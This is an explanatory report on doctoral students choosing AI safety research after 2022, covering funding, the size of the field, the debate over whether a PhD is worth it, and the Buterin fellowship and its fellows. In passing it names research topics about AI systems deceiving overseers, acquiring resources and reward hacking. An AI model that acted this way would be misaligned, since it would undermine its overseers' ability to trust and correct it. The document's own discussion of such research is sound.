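# PhD students and early-career academics who chose AI safety research after 2022

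## What choosing a safety topic involves for a doctoral student

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making a system pursue what its designers or users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), robustness, tests for dangerous abilities, and technical work on governance. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, more graduate students have written dissertations on safety, and a few of them have become professors.

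A dissertation takes a long time compared with how quickly AI safety research changes. People who earned computer science doctorates in the United States in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, which draws on a census of doctorate recipients. Their median age at graduation was 30.

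US departments close PhD applications around December, so most students who started in autumn 2023 had applied within weeks of ChatGPT's release. At the median pace, they will graduate in 2029. Anyone who has already finished a US dissertation on safety almost certainly enrolled before ChatGPT existed, and was either already interested in safety or changed topic partway through.

In the United States, students can apply to a PhD program straight from a four-year bachelor's degree, as *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA* explains. Many other countries expect a master's first. According to *The Graduate School Application Form*, from the Computing Research Association, a faculty committee oversees admission in North American computing departments, and research groups often read the applications in their own area. An applicant who writes about alignment therefore does better in a department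 where a faculty member cares about it.

Competition for doctoral places is heavy. CRA's *Doctoral Programs*, based on its 2025 survey of departments, records 47,267 applications and 5,955 offers, or about one offer for every eight applications, though not every department reported both. Among 63 departments that reported every year, applications rose by 78% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of new computer science students fell from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446.

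### Who pays, and what the money is for

Few of these students pay for the degree themselves. Universities waived tuition for 87% of the 2024 computer science graduates, and CRA's *Deciding on Admission Offers* says that funding typically lasts for the whole degree but isn't guaranteed. Students usually have to work for their living stipend. CRA's *Graduate Support* gives the numbers for 2025.

| Type of support | Students | Share paid from outside the university | Median nine-month stipend | What the student does for it |
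|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistantship | 9,631 | 60% | $27,450 | Research, usually on the advisor's project |
| Teaching assistantship | 7,722 | 1% | $26,496 | Teaching and grading |
| Full fellowship | 1,211 | 34% | $34,000 | The student's own research |

Funding limits the choice of topic most for research assistants. Funders award grants for stated goals, and a student on a grant has to do research that serves those goals, as *A Very General Guide to PhD and Fellowship Applications* notes. A student on a robustness grant can do safety research by attacking chat models, but a student on a medical imaging grant would find it harder to work on safety. The guide overstates the constraint when it says that all of an applicant's funding will come from an advisor's grants, since universities themselves pay for about 40% of research assistants.

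A student whose advisor has no suitable grant can get funding by working as a teaching assistant, though this takes time away from research. In *CS PhD Information Sessions*, Swanson told applicants to the University of California, San Diego, that students commonly fall back on teaching assistantships and that he knew of no student doing reasonably well who had left for lack of money.

An outside fellowship gives a student even more freedom, because the money belongs to the student and can support almost any topic an advisor will agree to supervise. The Future of Life Institute's Buterin Fellowship, for doctoral work on preventing AI catastrophe, is one example. But fellowships are scarce. In CRA's survey, about 6% of supported students are full fellows, and most of those get the money from their own university.

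The University of Virginia's *Information for Prospective Graduate Students* claims a second benefit. A student who brings a National Science Foundation fellowship costs the department less and so gets "an enormous edge" in admission. The calendar takes away much of that edge, because departments decide in January and early February and the foundation announces its awards in April. CRA suggests that a rejected applicant who then wins one write back to the department, since it can do no harm. (The Virginia page also denies that these fellowships make a student any richer. CRA's medians, which cover fellowships of every kind, point the other way by several thousand dollars.)

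A student with a fellowship still needs an advisor who knows the subject. The advisor suggests problems, reads drafts, is often a co-author, and later writes the most important letter of recommendation. CRA advises applicants that faculty research interests will matter more in the long run than a fellowship, which seems right for a student with an unusual topic.

Employers look for published papers, above all first-author papers at large peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Universities also want strong recommendation letters and a research plan that could keep a group of students busy for years. The Computing Research Association found that, among new US computing PhDs in 2025 whose jobs were known, 62% were in industry and 32% in academia. A safety student on either route has to write papers that satisfy reviewers who may have no interest in safety.

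A European doctorate is usually shorter than an American one and begins later. At Cambridge it takes three to four years and involves no courses, and the university typically admits people who already hold a master's degree. The student and the department agree on a topic, and the stipend typically comes from university trusts, so supervisors seldom have to find the money. Grants therefore constrain these students less than they would in the United States, but three years leave little time to change direction. A student who entered in autumn 2023 could be finishing now. Some European programs are more flexible. Doctoral students in computer science at the Max Planck Society can put off choosing an area or an advisor until the end of a preparatory phase (*Program Structure*).

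### The position in 2022

A student who wanted to work on alignment in 2022 had few professors to write to. The best evidence is *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), a head count posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that has long promoted and funded work on AI risk. It lists every organization McAleese could find that worked on reducing existential risk from advanced AI. Only eight entries in its technical table were university groups: centers at Berkeley and Oxford, smaller groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and in Prague, and three professors listed by name, Sam Bowman, Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger. Together they had about 68 people.

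Some students worked without such a group. McAleese put 80 people under "Other", most of whom he found by going through the authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. The category included independent researchers and people doing master's degrees or PhDs on safety at institutions he didn't list separately.

Most potential advisors had not considered AI safety. In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that only 39% had heard of AI alignment. When asked whether they would work on it, some said yes or had already tried. Others felt unqualified or wanted to see more literature first. A doctoral student could also have wanted more literature, and with more reason, since a student needs earlier papers to build on.

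After ChatGPT's release, students could try to break a widely used chat model, measure how it failed and train it to fail less, and machine-learning conferences know how to judge such experiments. The mix of topics shifted accordingly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of papers at AI conferences, found that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together rose from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 18% to under 1%. Shares for years with fewer than fifty safety papers are unstable, so the 2020 figures are rough, but the shift is probably too large to be explained by that. The safety research that became easier to choose after 2022 was therefore largely different from the research McAleese had been counting.

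### How many people work on it

The most quoted figures for the size of the field come from McAleese, who estimated that technical safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 (two people working half time count as one). *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the number at about 600.

The 2022 and 2025 headcounts are both educated guesses. The 2022 table adds up to 277 people, with a range from 99 to 558. For 2025, McAleese looked at each organization's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then made what he called "an intuitive guess", which gave a total of 604 people at 67 active organizations. Readers questioned several entries. For example, he listed 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40.

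The doubling is less certain than either total. The 2025 table includes university groups that were already active in 2022 but missing from the earlier table. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, which McAleese dates to 2018, accounts for 20 people, and Sharon Li's group at Wisconsin, which he dates to 2020, accounts for another 10. Some of the growth therefore comes from a better search. However, the 2022 table also counted 80 people under "Other", and the later table has no equivalent row for people outside any listed organization, which makes the growth look smaller.

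Roughly 130 of the 604 people on the 2025 list belong to about fifteen university groups. But the list counts people by organization, so it omits a student who writes a safety dissertation under a professor known for computer vision or natural language processing. A technical safety researcher at a university raised this objection when the post came out, and McAleese accepted it.

The listed university groups may leave out many doctoral students who work on safety. The departments in CRA's survey had nearly 17,000 computer science doctoral students in 2025. If one in fifty worked on safety, that would be about 340 people, well over twice the number in all the listed groups. Nobody has measured the fraction. The figure of 600 is best read as a count of people at organizations that identify with safety, and it is a poor guide to how many doctoral students chose the subject.

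### What other researchers know about it

A student's safety papers go to reviewers and hiring committees from the rest of machine learning, so it matters what those people have heard of. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the addresses came from NeurIPS papers, and around 100 were for PhD students in machine learning. He also wrote to fellows of the Cambridge ERA:AI program, a safety fellowship he was on, and they made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. Two thirds of respondents were academics, but he does not report the graduate students separately.

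Respondents rated how well they knew four safety terms. For the alignment problem, 47% knew it well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and 21% for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should aim at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. (Field's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. His own table contradicts this, since 37% knew at least a little about it.)

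Academics knew the more specialized safety terms less well than respondents overall did. About 70% of academics had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Specialists also do not know each other's vocabulary in ordinary machine learning. In the same survey, 44% of academics were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a textbook topic. Only 30% of academics were unfamiliar with the alignment problem, and 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

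Field's data give only weak support to his further suggestion that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of that correlation could come from the safety researchers in the sample, at most ten people, who both knew the terms and worried about the risks. Field also had people read a short passage on AI risk, and their views hardly changed. A student may therefore be unable to persuade a skeptical advisor by suggesting things to read.

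### Why students chose it

No representative survey of why PhD students chose safety appears to exist. The closest is a survey of general career preferences by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Its 254 respondents were recent AI PhD graduates from leading US universities, and were representative by gender, nationality and country of employment. A doctoral student at Boston College recruited safety researchers through *Seeking participants for study of AI safety researchers* for dissertation interviews about meaning and motivation, but no results seem to have come out.

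The remaining evidence comes from individual cases described in fellowship announcements, personal websites, forum posts and interviews. These can show that a route was open, who paid, what the person said about the choice and where it led, but not how common the route was or what the same person would have done without the money. People who tried safety research and then moved to something else rarely write about it. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which collects interviews with people already in the field, says that its sample is not random and is affected by survivorship bias. Three of the interviewees had dropped out of a PhD and gone on to safety work, so a list of safety dissertations would miss them.

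Stated reasons also need careful reading. An applicant to a safety fellowship has a strong incentive to sound moved by the danger, while a candidate for a professorship has reason to sound like a computer scientist with broad interests. The same person may write both statements within five years and mean both. Documents from the time of the choice are better evidence than recollections, since a research plan from 2022 records what the student intended before anyone knew how ChatGPT would change the market for that work.

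## The dispute over whether to start a PhD at all

People who want to work on AI safety have publicly debated whether a PhD is worth the time since at least 2023, mostly in short essays on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site with many of the same readers. The comments are often as informative as the essays.

Lawsen gave an early answer in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, published on 22 March 2023. He was an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, and its guide to the field, *AI safety technical research*, repeats his conclusion almost word for word. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan made the fullest case for the degree in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, published in late November 2024, shortly before that winter's deadlines, lists their essay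 as further reading. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, also published later, recommends their essay to readers who want the other side.

### Training as a research lead

The essay by Gleave and colleagues presents Gleave's opinions, which his co-authors drafted from conversations with him. Gleave did a PhD at Berkeley and founded FAR.AI, a non-profit for alignment research. Despite the essay's broader title, he recommends a PhD mainly to people who want to become research leads, who come up with research ideas, choose among them and decide how to respond to the results. He thinks other preparation is better for most other roles. A future research engineer will learn faster on a good engineering team, and a PhD is of limited use in communications, project management, field building or operations.

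Gleave's main argument for a PhD is that students get faster feedback on their research ideas. Testing an idea can easily take six months, so someone working alone finds out about twice a year whether an idea was any good. An experienced advisor can often spot a dead end at once, so a student can get an opinion on a new idea every week. Over time the student learns to predict what the advisor, other professors, postdocs and senior students will think, and eventually starts to disagree with them. Gleave takes that disagreement as a sign that the student is becoming a research lead. He expects the process to take around five years.

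Gleave thinks the alternatives to a PhD usually train people less well. Independent researchers have plenty of freedom but rarely a mentor, and by his estimate most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Junior staff at companies and non-profits have colleagues to learn from, but their managers tend to decide what they work on. A doctoral student with a relaxed advisor has three to five years of funding, which he thinks is enough to try two or more risky research agendas.

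The evidence that PhDs produce research leads is weak. Gleave observes that most research leads in industry seem to have a PhD, and 80,000 Hours says "the vast majority" do. Neither gives a count, and Gleave reviewed the 80,000 Hours guide, so the two claims are not independent. Departments also admit people who already look like promising researchers, some of whom would have become research leads without a PhD.

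One reader objected that many PhDs teach bad habits, such as writing to sound clever, treating ideas as property and, in some cases, committing fraud. The reader thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a PhD under an advisor who tolerates this. The person who replied accepted much of the criticism but rejected the conclusion, arguing that even a mediocre PhD trains students to use baselines, repeat runs with different random seeds and report confidence intervals, and that safety research by people without that training often lacks all three. This person had seen students of flawed advisors turn out fine, but admitted that this might be because admissions had selected people likely to do well anyway.

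Gleave and colleagues concede that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would make AI safer. Students in a department where nobody works on alignment have to learn that at workshops or through internships. Gleave would probably choose an engineering job at a top safety non-profit over a PhD in a low-ranked program with no safety researchers.

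### Reasons not to start

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* draws on its author's experience of starting and quitting a technical AI safety PhD in Germany. The author is less sure that the arguments hold elsewhere. A PhD takes three to seven years depending on where it is done, which is a long time for anyone who expects advanced AI soon. Supervision can be weak, perhaps one meeting a week with a professor who has many students and doesn't know the topic well. Months or years can pass before a student learns whether a project was worth doing.

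Gleave and the critic both care a great deal about feedback, but they reach opposite conclusions because they have different advisors in mind. Gleave describes a leading researcher who judges ideas every week, while the critic describes one who is too busy to. Both say the mentor can matter more than the type of institution. An applicant would therefore learn more by talking to a professor's current students than by deciding whether PhDs are good in general.

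The two sides also disagree about credentials, though their claims are compatible because they concern different employers. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that degrees matter very little in machine learning and AI safety, and says that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. It accepts that professors need a PhD and that the degree adds credibility in governance. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that "the world is credentialist" and gives government agencies as an example. Someone who hopes to join an AI company can do without a PhD more easily than someone who hopes to advise a ministry, though those two famous team heads are weak evidence of an ordinary applicant's chances.

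The critic's other main complaint is that academics are far from where AI systems get built. The critic thinks most papers change nothing, partly because academics don't know which problems are urgent inside the companies. But working inside a company has drawbacks too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A doctoral student has less information about frontier models but doesn't need a company's permission to publish.

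When a reader asked how much the shortage of computing power matters, the critic called it a "medium-sized deal". Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but someone with a larger budget then has to like it enough to try it at scale. Interpretability, attacks on models, benchmarks and theory are less affected. Even so, the critic regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power.

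Another commenter gave the opposite advice, saying that anyone who wants to do research should take a PhD place if they can get one, because it is the easiest research funding to get without a doctorate. Students can still attend short programs along the way, the commenter added. The critic's own list of good reasons to start a PhD includes the argument that taking a place may add a safety researcher, since the place might otherwise go to someone with no interest in the subject. Safety jobs, by contrast, are scarce, and a safety organization that rejects one candidate will hire another who also cares about safety.

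Both sides agree that doctoral students are often unhappy. The critic expects most people to be happier in another job. Gleave suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment non-profits are about as unhappy, and that much of the strain comes from learning to lead research in any setting. If he is right, avoiding a PhD mainly spares people this strain if they also give up on becoming research leads.

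### Leaving early

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* addresses people who have finished a short research program such as MATS and don't know what to do next. Its case for applying is easier to accept than a case for enrolling, because applying takes a few days to a few weeks, costs around $80 per university, and leaves the applicant until September to decide whether to start. Someone who doesn't apply has to wait a year for the next chance. The author had applied the previous winter while unsure about doing a PhD, received several good offers, and was still undecided when the post came out.

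One reader objected that two weeks was too little time to apply, citing estimates from ChatGPT and Claude of roughly 40 to 60 hours for a single university. Others called the estimates far too high, and one had received a machine learning PhD offer after two weeks' preparation. The exchange persuaded at least one software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area to apply. The engineer, who wanted to work on scalable oversight and on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, made Berkeley their first choice and was quickly promised two of the three recommendation letters.

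The post also claims that starting a PhD doesn't commit anyone to six years, because a student can leave when something better comes up. 80,000 Hours agrees that it is "relatively easy to drop out". *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who did this and is glad of it, but who had committed, before starting, to reviewing the decision later. The writer knows students who should leave and don't, partly because quitting feels like failing and letting people down. So the option to leave is most useful to someone who sets a date for the review in advance.

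The post that urges people to apply warns that a student who quits may upset the advisor and hurt the safety community. A professor who has lost a student this way might hesitate to take another with the same interests. Advisors also leave, sometimes for AI companies. One commenter recommended US graduate school as one of the easiest routes to long-term permission to work in the country, but a student who relies on enrollment to stay there can't quit as freely.

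### Timelines against personal fit

Lawsen argued that timelines, which are estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work, should count for less than how well a person suits a particular PhD. His first point was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive well after the median forecast. In early 2023, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus had a median date of July 2027 for AGI, but forecasters gave a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years away when he wrote.

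Lawsen used these figures to estimate roughly that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value. He divided 41 by 91 because forecasters gave a 9% chance that the question had already resolved. On those numbers, a delay that made someone a little more than twice as effective would make up for the lost value. He told readers not to take the forecast at face value, because nobody predicts this sort of thing reliably.

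He also argued that a PhD is closer to a junior research job than to extra years of school. His examples of useful work by students were Alex Turner's thesis and a paper Collin Burns wrote in the second year of his PhD. Someone who takes a job instead also spends the first couple of years learning the basics.

One commenter objected that Lawsen hadn't shown what his title claims. The commenter argued that if forecasts have shortened, fewer people should do PhDs, and each applicant should need a better personal fit to justify one. Lawsen replied that he disagreed somewhat about how much the ideal number of PhDs had changed, and more about whether to plan careers by first deciding what share of a community should do each kind of work.

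A second commenter argued that work done early is worth more. The safety community was probably growing by over 40% a year, and might still be growing by 10–20% when the danger arrived, so an extra person would make a larger difference now than later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people can't do in one year what ten can do in ten. The commenter accepted that shortening the median AGI forecast from 25 years to 20 would hardly matter, but thought the chance of AGI within ten years should weigh heavily.

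Lawsen accepted that the effect was real and listed others that work in the opposite direction. Researchers will know more about the systems they need to make safe as those systems get closer. Research leads may become more useful as more junior people who need direction join the field. Leaving a PhD is easier than entering one, so a student can react if forecasts shorten, though not if they shorten because AGI has arrived. The claim in his title holds up reasonably well for someone choosing between forecasts of 20 and 25 years, but less well for someone choosing between three and ten.

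### An illustration with assumed numbers

In an example with assumed numbers, one person skips the PhD and produces 1 unit of useful research a year. Another spends five years on a PhD, producing q units a year during it and 3 units a year afterwards. After T years, with T at least five, the first person has produced T units and the second 5q + 3(T − 5). The totals are equal when T = 7.5 − 2.5q.

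A student who produces nothing useful during the degree (q = 0) catches up after 7.5 years. One who works at half the other person's rate (q = 0.5) catches up after 6.25 years.

Lawsen is right that students do useful work, but even raising their yearly output, q, from 0 to 1 brings the break-even date forward by only 2.5 years. Output after the degree matters far more. If the graduate produces m units a year instead of 3, the break-even time becomes 5(m − q)/(m − 1).

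| Yearly output after the PhD | Break-even if q = 0 | Break-even if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 7.5 years | 6.25 years |
| 2 units | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.5 units | 15 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 units | 30 years | 17.5 years |

The figure of a threefold gain comes from a commenter on Gleave's essay, who called it plausible because a few researchers account for much of the value. Nobody seems to have measured the gain.

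The example also favors the PhD by assuming that the person without one never improves. If a good job trained that person to produce 2 units a year from the sixth year on, then with q at 0.5 the graduate would catch up after 7.5 years, not 6.25. If the job brought them to 3 units, the graduate would never catch up. The result therefore depends mostly on how much more someone would learn in the PhD than in the job they would otherwise take, which is what Gleave and his critic disagree about.

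The argument about field growth can be added to the same example. If a unit of work now is worth 10–20% more than a unit next year, the graduate catches up after 6.7 to 7.6 years instead of 6.25. At a steady 40%, the graduate never catches up, although the commenter expected growth to slow.

If AGI were known to be less than six years away, the break-even time would be a deadline and nobody should start a PhD. But the date is unknown. Suppose AI has the same chance each year of ending the usefulness of human research, and a 50% chance of doing so within three years. A student then has about a 31% chance of any useful time after a five-year degree. If the student produces half a unit a year during the degree (q = 0.5) and three units a year afterwards, the expected total is still about 29% higher than without a PhD, because the long careers possible if AI takes longer make up for the other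 cases. If the graduate produces 1.5 units a year instead, the expected total is about 18% lower than without a PhD.

Another commenter on Gleave's essay warned against confusing AGI "within ten years" with AGI in about ten years, since it might come after only one year. The warning is sound, but the commenter's conclusion that people should start research as soon as possible follows only if the gain from the PhD is small.

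### Starting in 2027

Someone who wants to start a US PhD in autumn 2027 has to apply around December 2026 and, at the median pace, will graduate in 2033. Several forecasts put very capable AI well before then. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, which would fall in this student's second semester. That is a company's goal, not a prediction that human researchers will have nothing left to do. Even if that happened by then, the student would have lost very little by choosing the PhD, because a job would also have offered only a few months of work.

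Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, told a physics and AI conference at Stanford in June 2026 that AGI might come within three years. The Chinese technology site Huxiu published a translation of the talk as *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). He said the computing power used to train the largest models had grown about ten-million-fold in a decade, and warned that a single prompt to a general model might soon outdo a project that took a researcher two years. He therefore no longer considers the route from PhD to postdoc to tenure safe. But he named interpretability and safety among the fields worth entering, so his talk is a weaker argument against doing a safety PhD than against planning a whole academic career around one.

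Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, said in an interview reported in Financial Express' *'Law and Med school are no longer safe'* that AI itself would "be gone" by the time a new student finished a PhD. He offered no model or probability in that report.

Other forecasts are longer. In July 2026 the Metaculus community's median for the first general AI system was October 2032, a few months before the student starting in 2027 would graduate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives an expert median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Some of the difference comes from the institute's demanding definition of AGI. If the experts are right, the student could work for more than fifteen years after graduating, and even a modest gain from the PhD would make up for the time spent on it. The Metaculus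 date counts heavily against the PhD if it is treated as a fixed deadline. If it is the middle of a wide range, as in the illustration, a threefold gain after graduation is enough to favor the PhD.

In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, MIT professor Isola (2026) responds to students who worry that their plans will stop making sense halfway through. He tells them that a PhD student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, and that if the frontier moves, the student can move too. That is easier with a fellowship than on a grant with fixed goals. He also expects human expertise to matter for a long time, even if AI becomes smarter than people. Chu (2026) makes a similar argument in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, replying to a warning from an Anthropic researcher, probably Sohl-Dickstein. He expects policymakers and companies to value trustworthy people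 who can keep up with the machines and direct them. Isola and Chu may be right about expertise in general, but neither shows that a PhD is the quickest way to get it.

An applicant doesn't have to decide between these forecasts in December 2026, because the decision to enroll comes months later. A student who enrolls could plan to reconsider in summer 2028, when it will be clear whether OpenAI met its target and the student will know how good the advisor is.

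## The Buterin PhD Fellowship and its seventeen fellows

The Buterin PhD Fellowship pays for an entire doctorate on preventing AI from causing an existential catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research and campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, launched it in September 2021 with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, the fellowship covers tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and pays a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada. The institute adjusts the stipend to local conditions elsewhere. Fellows also get $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. This is a yearly sum according to the *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) from the Center for Human-Compatible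 AI (CHAI), a safety research center at Berkeley where several fellows have worked. Short-listed applicants can claim back their application fees for up to five PhD programs.

The $40,000 annual stipend is less generous than it looks, since it comes to $30,000 over nine months, slightly more than the median research assistant gets and less than the median full fellow. The fellowship's five years are also shorter than the median US doctorate in computer science, so a typical student would need the extension. The main attraction is independence from an advisor's grants.

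CHAI's notice said the award was for people starting PhDs in 2022, not for existing students. Within two weeks the institute had opened it to current students who would otherwise have no funding for this kind of research. The institute received almost 100 applications from 18 countries for the doctoral award and a matching postdoctoral one, Gilgallon (2021) reported in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter*. A panel of 25 outside academics chose eight doctoral students and one postdoc, roughly one applicant in eleven, according to Jones (2022) in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*.

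Most of the fellows applied before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its release did not draw the first two classes to AI safety. The first application deadline was 29 October 2021. The second, advertised by first-class fellows Chen and Jin (2022), was 15 November 2022, fifteen days before the release.

### What the institute counts as existential safety

The institute defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for example by causing human extinction. Fellows can study the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and which research would make it less likely. They can also do technical work that, if successful, would help reduce the risk to "extremely low levels".

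The institute's examples of technical work include designing objectives that give an AI system no incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources, protecting advanced systems from cyberattack, and building benchmarks for problems that other safety researchers have identified. Interpretability research counts to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could cause a catastrophe in new kinds of situations.

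The fellowship does not automatically cover two large areas of computer science. One is preventing harms short of an existential catastrophe, such as collisions between self-driving cars or discrimination by software that predicts who will reoffend. The institute calls this work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. The other is making AI systems more competent in general, for instance by improving generative models. A student can still do either if it is part of "a coherent plan" for reducing existential risk.

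The definition therefore restricts the purpose of a dissertation more than its methods. Suppose two students use the same interpretability technique. One studies whether a language model that behaves well in tests would deceive people once it had more power, and qualifies easily. The other studies why a hospital's scan classifier makes mistakes, and would have to explain how the findings apply to catastrophic risks. Few computer science students have to write such an explanation, and the requirement probably steers applicants toward topics whose connection to those risks needs little explanation.

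After that, the institute relies heavily on the advisor. The call for the class of 2024 required every advisor to confirm that they would support the student's work on existential safety, and any new advisor to do the same. First-year students who hadn't yet settled on an advisor needed only one willing professor. Fellows also had to submit a progress report of about one page each year. Professors have an obvious reason to agree, since the student arrives with funding. The confirmation is therefore better evidence that a professor will tolerate safety research than that they will help with it, particularly if the idea is exploratory and hard to publish.

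Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded AI safety research, allowed students more latitude. It chose its doctoral fellows partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects and then gave them "a broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable, according to *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). Its 2022 class included Daniel Kunin, a Stanford student who used tools from physics to model how neural networks learn. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, Kunin would have needed a plan for applying that work to existential risk.

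The institute seems to apply its definition broadly. It lists fifteen papers as results of the fellowship, and eleven come from the lab of one fellow, Zhijing Jin, who works on language models. Several of those eleven clearly relate to safety, such as one on a new training method for making language models safer. Others are about models' political biases or how content moderation differs between countries. These could be part of a larger plan for reducing existential risk, but the institute doesn't describe one, and it may have listed everything the lab sent.

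### Who the fellows are

The Future of Life Institute has published two versions of its list of fellows. One has fifteen people: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. The other has seventeen. It adds Joie Zhang and Lisa Thiergart in a class of 2026, and moves Yawen Duan from the class of 2023 at Cambridge to the class of 2026 at Oxford. The institute doesn't explain the move. Duan may have deferred, changed university or won a second award. Six fellows are at Berkeley in both versions.

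The table follows the longer list. The subjects are what fellows planned to study or said they were interested in around the time of the award, and their finished dissertations may be about something else. An empty cell in the last column doesn't mean the fellow has no job.

| Fellow | Class | University during the PhD | Advisor | Subject around the time of the award | Present post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
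| Usman Anwar | 2022 | Cambridge | David Krueger | Learning constraints from demonstrations; limiting side effects; generalization | Final-year PhD student |
| Stephen Casper | 2022 | MIT | | Interpretable and robust AI | |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | 2022 | ETH Zurich | Andreas Krause | Safe reinforcement learning | |
| Erik Jenner | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Aligning very powerful AI systems with human values | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
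| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich | Bernhard Schölkopf and three others | Language processing for social good; causality | Assistant professor, University of Toronto |
| Erik Jones | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Robustness of future machine-learning systems | |
| Alexander Pan | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Jacob Steinhardt | Alignment, adversarial robustness and anomaly detection | |
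| Johannes Treutlein | 2022 | UC Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Robust objectives; learned optimization | |
| Caspar Oesterheld | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon | | | |
| Kayo Yin | 2023 | UC Berkeley | | | |
| Luke Bailey | 2024 | Stanford | Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma | Safer and more robust AI models | |
| Angira Sharma | 2024 | Oxford | | | |
| Samyak Jain | 2025 | UC Berkeley | | | |
| Jared Moore | 2025 | Stanford | | | |
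| Yawen Duan | 2026 (or 2023) | Oxford (or Cambridge) | | | |
| Lisa Thiergart | 2026 | Oxford | | | |
| Joie Zhang | 2026 | University of Washington | | | |

Most fellows in the first class studied under the few professors who already worked on alignment. Stuart Russell advised Jenner and Treutlein, whose plans appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Johannes Treutlein*. Jacob Steinhardt advised two more, according to the institute's *Erik Jones* and *Alexander Pan*. David Krueger advised Anwar, so three professors advised five of the eight fellows. A rule that every advisor must vouch for the research would tend to produce this pattern. The applicant pool would too, since someone who reviewed applications one year found that most came from a handful of universities.

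The classes shrank as more students became interested in safety. The institute appointed eight fellows in 2022 and never more than three in a year after that. Its spending fell less than the number of fellows, because Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of five members of the first class, leaving the institute to fund the equivalent of about five and a half full awards. A shortage of good candidates probably does not explain the rest of the drop, since the same reviewer thought most of the applications were outstanding and believed the program could grow without losing quality.

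### Erik Jenner

Jenner earned a physics degree at Heidelberg in 2020 and then a master's in AI at Amsterdam. Before his PhD, he worked with CHAI on reward learning, in which a system infers a goal from people's behavior or judgments, so nobody has to specify it exactly. That work included interpreting the reward models that such systems learn and developing a theory of how reward functions are structured, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jenner*.

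The dated posts on Jenner's LessWrong profile, *Erik Jenner*, begin in July 2020, two years before he enrolled. One from April 2022 is about reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what people wanted. He and Treutlein started at Berkeley that autumn (CHAI, 2022). During his first semester, he posted a response to a set of arguments against AI existential risk.

His research then shifted from rewards toward the internal workings of neural networks. In February 2023 he published an agenda for formalizing abstractions of computations, or simplified descriptions of what a program or network is doing. In April 2024 he introduced readers to mechanistic anomaly detection, an approach to detecting when a model produces an ordinary-looking output for unusual internal reasons. Two months later he posted evidence that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead. He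 still did some work on rewards. The publication list *Erik Jenner*, from Gleave's non-profit FAR.AI, includes a 2024 paper on measuring how much two reward functions differ.

A student on a reward-learning grant might have had to ask the funder before making that move. In 2022, Jenner planned to find principled ways of aligning very powerful systems, a goal broad enough to cover all his later work.

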